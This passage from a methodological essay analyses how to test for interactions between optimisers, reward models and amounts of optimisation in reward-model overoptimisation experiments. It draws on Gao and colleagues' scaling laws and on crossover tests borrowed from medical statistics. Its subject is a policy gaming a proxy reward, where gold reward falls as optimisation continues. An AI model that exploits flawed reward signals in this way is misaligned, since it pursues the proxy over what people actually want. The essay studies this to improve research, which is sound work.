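Two of these scales are straight-line rescalings at any given moment, yet one ended at 0.03% and the other at 67.0%. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards disrupt the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict future reward, and that bounded rewards prevent this. The balance between the reward and the KL penalty may also have contributed, since a stronger penalty raised the win rate and lowered the proxy reward in another of their tests.

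The choice of zero point also mattered. A sigmoid of the raw score did much worse than a sigmoid of the score minus the score of a single reference response.

These figures exaggerate how much the scale affects what a model can achieve. They come from the end of training, when the worst runs had already collapsed, and Fu and colleagues say their method does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. The method also made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic.

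Wang and colleagues give a more general reason for flattening the proxy at the top. Suppose that judges prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference between them, and the reward model probably cannot detect it reliably. Yet with raw rewards and β = 1, tilting multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the logarithm of the sigmoid, the factor is only 1.01.

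This argument also applies to gold reward. If people care little about the step from 99% to 99.9%, then value flattens out as gold reward rises. By the curvature rule, a lead that narrows in mean gold reward should then also narrow in value, provided that the outputs within each cell are similar.

### When a decision depends on one scale

As in the mentoring example, a removable interaction can determine what someone should do. Suppose that switching to a safer optimiser halves the rate of harmful responses in two products that use different reward models, from 0.2% to 0.1% in one and from 4% to 2% in the other. Taking logarithms of the rates removes the interaction. But for every million responses, the switch prevents 1,000 harmful ones in the first product and 20,000 in the second. A developer who can switch only one product should choose the second if both are equally popular and the harms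 are equally serious.

Epidemiologists make the same case for measuring interactions in risks rather than their logarithms. Berrington de González and Cox note that differences in probability translate directly into numbers of people, which may make them preferable for public health. The practical question in the study of smoking and asbestos was whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. The answer depended on how many cancers the help would prevent, so the relevant test was whether the risks were additive. The results were consistent with additivity, which suggested that a special programme was unnecessary.

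Although the scale was right, the evidence for that conclusion was weak because the study had too little data. Smoking added 20.7 to the relative risk of people without asbestos exposure and 32.9 to that of people with it. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of people with both exposures ran from 20.1 to 88.6, so the study could not rule out a much larger benefit to asbestos workers from not smoking.

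The objection is correct, but it supports a narrower claim than papers often make. In the example, "The optimiser matters more under reward model 2" is true if the effect is measured by the number of harmful responses, but false if it is measured by the percentage reduction. Writers need to specify which quantity they mean, and the interaction is then a fact about that quantity.

Mean gold reward is also rarely the right quantity for such a decision. It measures how strongly judges prefer a response, and they might reject one response because it is rude and another because it is dangerous. To estimate expected harm, researchers would have to assign a harm to each output and then average, because they can't get the same estimate by rescaling the mean gold reward.

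If no decision fixes the scale, raw gold reward in log-odds is a sensible default, because the training objective set that scale before anyone saw the results. Win rates against a named opponent are easier to understand, and ranks are safer if the gold model's probabilities are unreliable.

It is still worth looking for a scale on which effects add because, as Berrington de González and Cox point out, results are easier to generalise once the interaction is gone. In the example with logarithms, the first three cells are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Additivity predicts a fourth cell of 0.9 on the raw scale, 1.5 for log(x) and 1.1 for log(x + 0.4). The last prediction is correct only because we chose the constant to match. If the same constant also predicted the results for a new optimiser or reward model, that would be evidence that the scale describes more than one table.

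## How much evidence does a crossover need?

To show that the better optimiser changes with the reward model, we need good evidence that one optimiser wins under one reward model and loses under another. A significant interaction term is not enough, because the usual test checks only whether the optimiser's effect is equal under the two reward models. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* explains this for subgroups of patients. If RL beats best-of-n by 0.2 under one reward model and by 1.0 under another, a large enough experiment will find a significant interaction even though RL wins under both.

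Two estimates with opposite signs are not enough to show a crossover either. In *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014) discuss a trial of 1,001 patients that tested whether cooling the body during surgery on a brain aneurysm improved recovery. Among men, 69% of those cooled had a good outcome, compared with 57% of the rest. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The interaction between cooling and sex was significant (p = 0.03). But the women's difference of about 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of 3.7 points, so cooling could easily have helped women slightly. Two tests for crossovers both gave p-values above 0.20.

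### The two-sign test

With two reward models, we can estimate the optimiser's effect under each and divide each estimate by its standard error. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, recommend declaring a crossover at the 5% level if the two ratios have opposite signs and both are more than 1.64 from zero. They derived the test independently of two statisticians who had published it in 1993.

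Suppose RL beats best-of-n by 0.4 under reward model 2, with a standard error of 0.15, and loses by 0.4 under reward model 1, with a standard error of 0.2. The standardised effects are 0.4/0.15 = 2.67 and −0.4/0.2 = −2.00. Both are significant, so there is significant evidence of a crossover. The p-value for the crossover is the one-sided p-value of the weaker effect, 0.023. In the ordinary interaction test, the contrast is 0.8 and its standard error is √(0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.25, so p = 0.001. A paper that reported only the p-value from the interaction test would exaggerate the evidence for a crossover.

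The crossover test has two parts but needs no correction for multiple testing, because both parts must pass. Suppose RL is far better than best-of-n under reward model 2 and ties with it under reward model 1. A false crossover then requires RL's estimated advantage under reward model 1 to fall more than 1.64 standard errors below zero, which happens 5% of the time. If the optimisers tie under both reward models, a false crossover requires two errors in opposite directions, which happens 0.5% of the time. The test is therefore very conservative when both effects are small.

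The cut-off of 1.64 assumes that the two estimates are uncorrelated or positively correlated. For example, if both reward models rank the same pool of best-of-n samples, a lucky pool raises best-of-n's score under both, so the correlation is positive. Miller and colleagues found that 1.64 also works for negative correlations down to about −0.75. They warn against instead resampling the data many times and counting how often the two effects have the same sign, because this procedure can have any false-positive rate when the estimates are correlated.

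Researchers who would also count a reversal of the reward models have two chances of finding an essential interaction, so they should raise the cut-off to 1.96 for both tests. The example above still passes narrowly.

Anyone claiming that an interaction is removable should show that both comparisons of the optimisers are significant in the same direction, and that both comparisons of the reward models are too. A non-significant result does not show that the interaction is removable.

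### The Gail–Simon test for several reward models

With many reward models, some estimates will have the wrong sign by chance. If RL's true advantage is one standard error under each of ten reward models, there is an 82% chance that at least one estimate will favour best-of-n. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test in 1985 that allows for this:

1. Divide the optimiser's effect under each reward model by its standard error, and square the result.
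2. Add up the squares for the reward models where the effect is positive. Do the same for those where it is negative.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums, Q, and compare it with a critical value.

SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives the p-value for q groups as

p = Σ C(q−1, h) / 2^(q−1) × P(χ²ₕ > Q), summed over h from 1 to q − 1,

where χ²ₕ is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. The formula describes the worst case without a crossover, in which one effect is enormous and the other q − 1 are exactly zero. Each of those zero effects has an even chance of landing on the wrong side, and h is the number that do. Solving for p = 0.05 gives these critical values:

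| Reward models | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical value of Q** | 2.71 | 4.23 | 5.43 | 6.50 |

For two reward models, the test is the same as the two-sign test, because 2.71 is the square of 1.645. In the worked example, the sums are 7.11 and 4.00, so Q is 4.00.

The test's result can depend on the scale. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, reprint Gail and Simon's data on a treatment in four groups of patients, measured in two ways. The table shows the effects, with standard errors in brackets, and the resulting tests:

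| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Q | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference in share disease-free at 3 years** | 0.163 (0.079) | −0.114 (0.069) | −0.047 (0.061) | −0.151 (0.055) | 4.28 | 0.088 |
| **Logarithm of relative hazard** | 0.531 (0.208) | −0.266 (0.182) | −0.030 (0.206) | −0.724 (0.207) | 6.52 | 0.030 |

The measures agree on all four signs, but only the second gives a significant crossover. (They are not exact rescalings of each other, because a hazard also reflects when patients relapsed.) An increasing rescaling of the cell means cannot change the true signs, but it can change how many standard errors separate an estimate from zero. Researchers should therefore choose the scale in advance, even when testing for a crossover.

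Researchers should also choose the test in advance. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) describes a newer approach that tests separately whether any effect is negative and whether any is positive, then reports the larger p-value. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) applies a test of this kind to the disease-free shares and obtains p = 0.040 instead of 0.088.

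The Gail–Simon test often misses real crossovers. Boos and colleagues simulated a treatment with a true crossover among five groups, using 20 patients per treatment in each group. The ordinary interaction test was significant in 77% of 1,000 simulations, the Gail–Simon test in 4%, and a related test that uses only the largest effect in each direction in 8%. The latter two tests detected crossovers much more often when the effects were large in both directions.

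### How many runs?

Let σ be the between-run standard deviation of a cell's gold reward when we repeat the whole training procedure. Suppose RL wins by σ under one reward model and loses by σ under the other. With n runs per cell, the standard error of each difference is σ√(2/n), so each standardised effect is √(n/2) on average.

We want an 80% chance that both effects pass. If they are independent, each needs a chance of √0.8, or 89.4%, which requires an average 1.25 above the cut-off. Setting √(n/2) = 1.645 + 1.25 gives n = 16.8. The experiment therefore needs about 17 runs per cell, or 68 in total. Smaller experiments are much more likely to find an interaction than to establish a crossover:

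| Runs per cell | Chance of a significant interaction | Chance of showing both signs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 11% |
| 5 | 61% | 23% |
| 8 | 81% | 41% |
| 17 | 98% | 81% |

These figures hold if the runs are independent, the estimated effects are normally distributed, and σ is known and the same in every cell. Estimating σ from the runs raises the requirement to about 18. Halving both effects roughly quadruples the requirement, to 67.

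The power to show both signs depends mostly on the smaller effect. If RL wins by 2σ under one reward model and loses by 0.5σ under the other, the interaction contrast is 2.5σ instead of the earlier 2σ, but with 17 runs per cell, the chance of showing both signs falls to 43%.

Researchers need fewer runs if they pair them by using each trained reward model with both optimisers. Chance variation in a reward model's training then affects both scores and partly cancels in the difference. When the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 9 reward models of each type are enough.

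### What counts as a run

Scoring one policy on more prompts does not show how much results vary between training runs. Suppose that gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, that σ is 0.2, and that an experimenter trains one policy per cell and scores it on 1,000 prompts. Counting every prompt as a replicate gives a standard error of 0.045 for the difference between two optimisers, but across repetitions of the training the difference has a standard deviation of 0.29. A difference of 0.2 would therefore appear to be 4.5 standard errors from zero when it is really 0.7.

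This mistake makes false crossovers common. If RL is much better under one reward model and exactly ties under the other, the two-sign test reports a crossover about 40% of the time instead of 5%. Adding more prompts makes the problem slightly worse, because it shrinks the reported standard error without reducing the variation between runs.

In most experiments, "reward model 1" means a recipe, such as 3 billion parameters trained on a certain number of comparisons. Each replicate should then have its own separately trained reward model and a policy trained against it. Ideally, each reward model also learns from a fresh sample of comparisons. If an experimenter trains one reward model and runs RL against it with five random seeds, the results apply to that particular set of weights, which may have an unusual flaw. They can support a claim about a single released reward model, but not about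 the recipe.

Three reward models with five RL runs each are only three replicates of the recipe. The simplest analysis averages the five runs for each reward model and compares the three averages. Best-of-n has no policy to train, so its results may vary less than RL's. Estimating the variation in each cell separately is therefore safer than assuming one σ for all of them.

### Tuning, checkpoints and the gold judge

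Experimenters sometimes choose settings, such as the strength of the KL penalty, by looking at gold reward. This favours whichever cell gets the most attempts. If ten settings are equally good and each has one run, the best of the ten will score about 1.5σ above their true average by luck. A team that tuned RL under one reward model and reused the settings under another could produce a crossover this way. Repeating the chosen setting with new seeds removes the luck, though every cell still needs a similar amount of tuning. Tuning on gold reward also gives the optimiser information that the proxy alone would not provide.

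Picking the checkpoint with the highest gold reward causes the same bias and also changes which outcome is being compared. In Wahi's example with proxy A, best-of-n had a slightly higher peak than tilting but ended much lower. Peak gold reward is a reasonable outcome if developers could use the gold judge to decide when to stop. Otherwise, the experimenter should fix the stopping point in advance or choose it by a rule that uses only the proxy. In either case, the rule should be the same in every cell.

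More runs cannot correct errors in the gold judge, because every run uses the same judge. Suppose the judge scores long answers too highly and RL produces longer answers than best-of-n. If this adds 0.5 to RL's advantage under both reward models, measured RL-minus-best-of-n differences of +0.4 and −0.4 correspond to true differences of −0.1 and −0.9. The interaction contrast is 0.8 either way, but RL is truly worse under both reward models, so there is no crossover. A constant bias in favour of one optimiser cancels out of the contrast but not the separate differences, so in this respect a crossover is more fragile than an ordinary interaction.

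We can calculate how much bias would make a result non-significant. In the worked example, the evidence for the crossover stops being significant if the judge favours RL by more than 0.15 or best-of-n by more than 0.07.

The bias may also differ between reward models. If the gold judge and one proxy started from the same pretrained model, they may share blind spots, and the judge will fail to detect some of the damage caused by optimising against that proxy. Miller and colleagues' adjustment for correlated estimates deals with random errors and does not correct this bias. A better check is to have the same outputs scored by people, or by a second judge trained on different data, and see whether both signs stay the same.

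### Testing larger tables

The Gail–Simon test detects only changes in which of two optimisers is better. It cannot detect changes in the order of the reward models, or the failures of double cancellation that can make an interaction essential without any crossover.

If we suspect a particular failure in advance, we can extend the logic of the two-sign test. The three-by-three table used earlier to show such a failure cannot be made additive because 3 is above 2, 8 is above 7 and 5 is above 4. If the true means could be made additive, at least one of these three comparisons would be a tie or go the other way. We can therefore reject additivity at the 5% level if all three differences are more than 1.64 standard errors above zero. If each mean has a standard error of 0.3, each difference of 1 has a standard error of 0.42, so all three pass at about 2.4 standard errors above zero.

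When we have no particular pattern in mind, we need a method that allows for the search. Dunn and Anderson's monotonic linear model works roughly as follows:

1. Consider every order of the cell means that an additive table could produce. Find the adjusted means that have such an order and are as close as possible to the observed means, giving more weight to the precisely measured ones.
2. Measure the remaining misfit. In the three-by-three table, the cheapest repair moves one offending pair together, for example by changing 4 and 5 to 4.5 each. The sum of squared changes is 0.5.
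3. Generate many artificial data sets by resampling, with the adjusted means as the true means and the same amount of noise as the real data. Repeat the search on each one.
4. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with at least as much misfit as the real one.

This approach has two advantages over the feasibility test, which treats the observed means as exact. Two means that swap places through noise add very little misfit, and the artificial data sets go through the same search as the real data. A small p-value is evidence that the interaction is essential, but a large one may only mean that the experiment was too small. Two or three runs per cell would also give the resampling very little information about the noise.

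### Evidence for a tie

A borderline interaction, in which the optimisers tie exactly under one reward model, is harder to establish than a crossover. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, show that the standard likelihood ratio test can never detect a borderline interaction. An estimated effect is practically never exactly zero, so two nonzero effects always fit the data perfectly.

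One suggestion is to test whether the larger effect is more than some multiple of the smaller one, such as 10 times. Another option is an equivalence test. We choose a margin too small to matter, say 0.1 points of gold reward, and treat the optimisers as practically tied if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. An estimated effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04 has an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so it passes. With a standard error of 0.1, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.18 and the test is inconclusive. Passing shows that the effect is small, not that it is zero, so an equivalence test cannot prove that the interaction is essential.

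Bayes factors can measure evidence for an exact tie by comparing how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Suppose the alternative to a tie is that the true effect comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04 then favours a tie by about 9 to 1. With a standard error of 0.2, the same estimate favours a tie by only about 2 to 1, although neither result is statistically significant. The Bayes factor also depends on the alternative: if the standard deviation of the true effect were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the more precise estimate would favour a tie by only 2.4 to 1.

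Bayman and colleagues used a Bayes factor to look for a crossover in the cooling trial. The data raised the probability that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other from 16% to 64%, although the Gail–Simon test was not significant. When they counted only effects of about 10 percentage points or more in each direction, the probability fell to practically zero. The first result therefore depended on the sign of a very small effect in women. Experiments on proxy failure could set a minimum effect in the same way, so that a reversal of 0.01 points gets little weight.

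### Interactions caused by the wrong statistical model

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, studied how often ordinary linear regression finds interactions absent from the process that generated the data. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each setting, each with 250 to 1,000 observations and two unrelated predictors that did not interact.

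For yes/no outcomes generated by a logistic model, linear regression had the correct false-positive rate when the outcome occurred half the time. When both predictors had strong effects and the outcome occurred more than 75% of the time, it produced too many false positives at every sample size, and larger samples made this worse. Logistic regression kept the rate at 5%. Linear regression also found false interactions in counts, in scores with a floor, even when the floor affected few observations, and in scores on a scale that stretched the high values.

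More data makes a removable interaction more likely to come out as significant. The made-up exploitation rates from earlier (10%, 25%, 25% and 50%) have no interaction in logits but a contrast of 10 percentage points. If we ignore variation between runs, a test on the percentages will be significant about 46% of the time with 250 outputs per cell and 96% of the time with 1,000.

Calling these results "false" assumes that the logit is the right scale. The warning still matters for researchers who want to draw conclusions about an underlying quality, especially if their gold judge gives marks out of 10 and many outputs get full marks. Domingue and colleagues recommend a model suited to the outcome, such as logistic regression for yes/no results or a model for censored data when there is a floor. They concede that there is no simple remedy when it is unknown how the scale is distorted.

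In all these simulations, the expected outcome was an increasing function of a sum of two effects. Such a function can produce a removable interaction but not a crossover between cell means, so comparing the signs directly avoids the problem, provided the standard errors are right. In the count data, linear regression underestimated the standard errors because it assumed the same spread everywhere. Fitting straight lines to gold reward as a function of KL distance is also risky, because the lines can cross where the actual curves do not. Comparing the optimisers at amounts of optimisation included in the experiment is safer.

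## Which interactions in the overoptimisation curves survive rescaling?

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the interaction between the reward model and the amount of optimisation survives every increasing rescaling of mean gold reward, because gold reward peaks at different KL distances for proxies of different sizes. Their comparison of best-of-n with RL also shows a crossover interaction, but between the optimiser and the amount of optimisation. Their published results don't settle whether the better optimiser depends on the reward model.

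### The two fitted laws

In the main comparison, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and each proxy learned from 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs (the rest were for validation). Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, without a KL penalty. They then plotted mean gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL distance, and fitted one curve for each optimiser:

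- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β can differ between optimisers and between proxies. A larger β makes overoptimisation set in sooner. To find the peaks, we set the derivatives to zero:

- For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and its height is α²/(4β).
- For RL, α − β log d − β = 0. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

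The caption of their plot of maximum best-of-n scores gives the formula α/(2β), which is the position of the peak, not its height. Reward models can rank differently on position than on height. A model with α = 1 and β = 0.2 has its peak at 2.5, with a height of 1.25, while one with α = 1.5 and β = 0.35 has an earlier peak, at 2.14, with a greater height of 1.61.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The RL law is less reliable near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, and they say it probably fails there. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the starting policy's gold rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than σ√2 × d. The RL law gives a gain of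 α − β log d per unit of d, which grows without limit as d shrinks, so for such rewards the law must fail near d = 0.

This defect produces two apparent crossovers, neither of which is good evidence about the real systems. Gao and colleagues found they could use the same α for every proxy size under RL, so all the fitted RL curves meet at d = 1, where log d is zero. Below that distance, the order of the proxies reverses and the weakest one gives the highest gold reward. The RL law also exceeds the best-of-n law whenever d is small enough, although RL actually improved more slowly.

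### Why a moving peak is an essential interaction

Suppose mean gold reward R under some reward model is highest at distance d*, so R(d*) > R(d) at every other distance d. Then g(R(d*)) > g(R(d)) for any strictly increasing function g. Rescaling mean gold reward with g can therefore change the height of the peak but not its position.

Now suppose gold reward peaks at one distance under reward model 1 and at a larger distance under reward model 2. Moving from the first distance to the second lowers gold reward under model 1 and raises it under model 2. These effects have opposite signs, so the interaction is essential.

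Here is an example using the best-of-n law with α = 1. The coefficients are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

| | d = 1.67 | d = 2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model 1 (β = 0.3)** | 0.83 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| **Reward model 2 (β = 0.2)** | 1.11 | 1.25 | +0.14 |

The usual KL formula gives n of about 43 and 1,400 for the two distances. Someone who chose n = 1,400 because it worked well with reward model 2 would lose a quarter of the available gold reward with reward model 1. Reward model 2 is better at every distance above zero, so a graph of the two curves would show no crossing. The crossover is that the better of the two amounts of optimisation differs between the reward models.

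The real curves have the same property. Under RL, α is the same for every proxy size and β falls as the proxy grows, so proxy sizes with different β have different fitted peaks. Under best-of-n, both coefficients change with proxy size. The peaks would coincide if α and β changed in proportion, but Gao and colleagues mention that the KL distance of the peak shifts when they scale up the reward model.

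The fall in gold reward makes the interaction essential. If the proxy were instead gold reward plus independent noise, with gold reward and noise normally distributed with standard deviations σ and τ, the expected gold gain from best-of-n would be eₙ × σ²/√(σ² + τ²), where eₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Only the first factor depends on n and only the second depends on the reward model, so taking logarithms removes the interaction. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind cannot make gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data.

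Changing the measure of optimisation can also remove the interaction. Let u be the distance as a fraction of the distance to the peak. Substituting the formulas for the peaks into the two laws gives:

- Best-of-n: R = peak height × u(2 − u)
- RL: R = peak height × u(1 − log u)

For either optimiser, as long as gold reward is positive, log R is now the sum of a term for the reward model and a term for u. This doesn't contradict the proof, because u is a different factor from d, and two reward models at the same u are generally at different KL distances. A developer needs gold scores to find the peak, so u is of little use for deciding when to stop.

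### What the argument needs

The fitted laws are convenient, but we don't need them to show that an interaction survives rescaling. It is enough to find two amounts of optimisation between which gold reward falls under one reward model and rises under another. For best-of-n, we can state these amounts as values of n, so errors in the KL formula don't affect the result.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied the shape of these curves without assuming a particular law. Their theorem, which covers best-of-n, states that true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. The curve can therefore rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily. If two reward models produce different patterns, there is usually a range of optimisation over which one curve rises and the other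 falls.

However, the theorem claims too much in covering every bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose that responses have these gold rewards, according to how the proxy ranks them:

| Proxy rank | Bottom 50% | 50–90% | 90–99% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold reward** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The expected gold reward of best-of-n is (0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + 2(1 − 0.99ⁿ). It has two turning points, rising to 0.67 at n = 4, falling to 0.48 at n = 17 and then climbing towards 2. The conclusion does hold if gold reward has at most one turning point as the proxy rank rises. That condition is plausible when the proxy is right about most responses and wrong about the very highest-scoring ones.

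The proof about peaks also covers only rescalings of the mean. A win-rate curve, such as those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, can peak at a different distance than the mean-reward curve for the same outputs, because a win rate transforms each output's score before averaging.

Individual prompts need not follow the average curve. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer was a sponge at n = 10 (gold score 0.48), a tornado at n = 100 (−0.34), and a pothole at n = 30,000 (0.55).

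### The size of the dataset and of the policy

With a 12-million-parameter proxy, more training comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. This suggests that the peak also moves with the amount of data, but α and β changed less regularly with data than with proxy size, so the fits don't clearly show that it does.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues also tried every combination of proxy size and dataset size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Above that, larger proxies generally improved faster. In a two-by-two table, this interaction is removable if the larger proxy has even a slight lead with little data, and borderline if the two proxies exactly tie there. To run the feasibility test on the whole grid, we would need the numbers behind the plot.

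The interaction between policy size and optimisation looks removable. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less. Suppose the smaller policy's gold reward rises from 0 at the start to 1.0 at the peak, and the larger policy's rises from 0.5 to 1.3. Both policies improve, and the larger one is better at both points. Its lead narrows from 0.5 to 0.3, so by the concavity rule it would also narrow on any concave scale.

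This classification depends on measuring both policies' scores from the same zero. Gao and colleagues also plot the RL runs with each starting from zero. In the example, the smaller policy would then rise from 0 to 1.0 and the larger from 0 to 0.8. The contrast is still −0.2, but the policies now tie at the start, so the removable interaction becomes borderline. Subtracting a different number from each policy's scores is not a rescaling of gold reward, so it can change the type of interaction.

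The two policies peaked at almost the same KL distance. If the peaks differ slightly, there is a crossover in the very short range between them, where one policy improves while the other gets worse. Detecting it would take precise measurements.

### Matching by KL distance or by proxy score

To compare best-of-n with RL, we have to decide when the two have applied the same amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues tried two ways of deciding this.

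As KL distance increased, RL was slower than best-of-n both to improve gold reward and to overoptimise. Its gold reward therefore peaks at a larger distance. Between the two peaks, further optimisation raises gold reward under RL but lowers it under best-of-n, so the interaction between optimiser and KL distance is essential.

RL was slower partly because best-of-n uses KL distance very efficiently. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that a best-of-n response beats one from the starting policy with probability n/(n + 1), as judged by the reward model used for selection. This is within 1 percentage point of the best win rate possible at the same KL distance, so RL has almost no room to do better by that measure. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the KL distance without affecting reward, and RL does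 worse if it makes them.

The match is also approximate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the standard formula for best-of-n gives only an upper bound on its KL distance. If a prompt has just two possible responses and the starting policy produces them equally often, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n draws rarely include the same response twice, so the error should be larger for prompts with short, predictable answers.

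The optimisers looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score. At low proxy scores, RL had a lower gold reward than best-of-n, but it reached a higher peak. RL must therefore be ahead at the proxy score where it peaks, if best-of-n can reach that score. This is a crossover interaction between the optimiser and the proxy score. The paper describes it from a plot and does not test whether both differences are larger than chance would produce.

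Changing the matching variable can create or remove a crossover because it changes which outputs we compare. Rescaling only relabels the scores of the same outputs. Suppose that gold reward depends on the proxy score alone, so the optimisers are equally good at any given proxy score. Suppose also that, with either reward model, best-of-n reaches a proxy score of 4 at a KL distance where RL has reached only 2. These are made-up gold rewards at that distance:

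| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-n (proxy score 4)** | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| **RL (proxy score 2)** | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Best-of-n has overoptimised against A but not against B, so RL scores higher under A and best-of-n scores higher under B. If we instead compare both optimisers at a proxy score of 2, each scores 0.8 under A and 0.9 under B. This removes the interaction, which no increasing rescaling of the table's four numbers could do.

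The results on the KL penalty give a real example. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in RL. Gold reward depended only on the KL distance that the policy reached, while a penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance. The type of interaction depends on how we match the runs:

- **By KL distance:** the penalty has no effect on gold reward, so there is no interaction on any scale.
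- **By proxy score:** a penalised run has a smaller KL distance than an unpenalised one. Its gold reward is therefore lower while both are approaching the peak and higher once both are past it. This is a crossover, provided that the proxy score keeps rising with distance.
- **By training steps:** the penalty acts like stopping early. It costs gold reward before the peak, but a strong enough penalty protects it later, when an unpenalised run would be declining. This is also a crossover.

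Matching by proxy score has its own problem when there are several reward models, because a score of 2 from one proxy need not represent as much optimisation as a score of 2 from another. Wahi warns that even the gap between proxy and gold reward changes with the proxy's units and zero point. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each proxy's scores to predict the gold model's preferences as accurately as possible.

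### Does the better optimiser depend on the reward model?

A crossover between optimiser and amount of optimisation does not show whether the better optimiser depends on the reward model. RL could start behind and move ahead at the same point under every reward model, in which case the same optimiser would lead under all of them at any given stage.

The answer can also vary with the amount. The next table applies the fitted laws to a small and a large proxy. The best-of-n coefficients are the same as before. For RL, α is 0.6 for both proxies, and β is 0.25 for the small one and 0.2 for the large one. All the coefficients are illustrative.

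| Where we compare | Best-of-n, small | Best-of-n, large | RL, small | RL, large | Type of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d = 1.67** | 0.83 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 | Removable |
| **d = 2.5** | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.93 | 1.04 | Crossover |
| **Each curve's own peak** | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.48 | Removable |

At d = 1.67, best-of-n does better than RL with both proxies. By d = 2.5, it has overoptimised against the small proxy and does worse than RL with it, but still does better with the large one. If each combination of optimiser and proxy stops at its own peak, RL does better with both proxies. The same curves can therefore support three different conclusions about which optimiser is better.

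Gao and colleagues report that larger reward models give better gold scores overall and that RL peaks higher than best-of-n, which fits the last row best. If both statements hold at every proxy size, any interaction between optimiser and reward model at the peaks is removable, because there are only two optimisers.

The published figures can't confirm this. They plot the fitted coefficients without tabulating them, and show the two optimisers over different ranges of KL distance. The paper does not test whether RL's advantage changes with proxy size. To settle the question, we would need the mean gold reward for each optimiser and proxy size at stated amounts of optimisation, from several separately trained reward models of each size.

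### A law with a "min" in it

Aouad and colleagues studied how gold reward depends on the number of training comparisons, which the earlier fits had not captured cleanly. They propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL distance allowed.

In their model, gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average. A KL budget of K allows selecting roughly the best of e^K responses, which gives a gain of σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest, so the gain also cannot exceed roughly σ√(2 log 2M). The lower of the two limits applies.

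Here is √min(log M, K) for two budgets and two datasets, of about 55 and 8,100 comparisons:

| | log M = 4 | log M = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **K = 4** | 2 | 2 |
| **K = 9** | 2 | 3 |

Neither more data nor a larger budget helps without the other. Exact ties like these make the interaction borderline, and therefore essential. The same happens in any two-by-two table from this law, unless one factor is the limit in all four cells. In that case the other factor has no effect and the table is additive.

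The theorems do not establish that the ties are exact, because they determine the gain only up to constant factors. Consider a smoother law, in which the gain is √(K log M / (K + log M)). It is always within a factor of √2 of √min(log M, K), but it has no ties, since more data and a larger budget always help at least a little. Its interaction is removable, because

−1/gain² = −1/K − 1/log M,

and −1/gain² is an increasing function of the gain. A law stated up to constant factors therefore can't tell us whether the interaction is borderline or removable.

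The constants also affect where the data stops being the limit. The experiments went up to n = 8,192, a KL distance of about 8.0, and used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, for which log M runs from 6.4 to 12.6. Taken literally, the law implies that gains would stop growing at about 3,000 comparisons, but they kept growing up to 300,000. This is compatible with the theory, whose lower bound contains roughly log √M instead of log M, but it means we cannot predict which cells should tie.

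The law also describes the best result within a budget, which can level off but never fall, whereas actual gold reward can fall when the optimiser uses too much of its budget. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. If exceeding that budget lowers gold reward, the peak in gold reward moves as the dataset grows, and the interaction between data and optimisation is a crossover instead of a borderline case.

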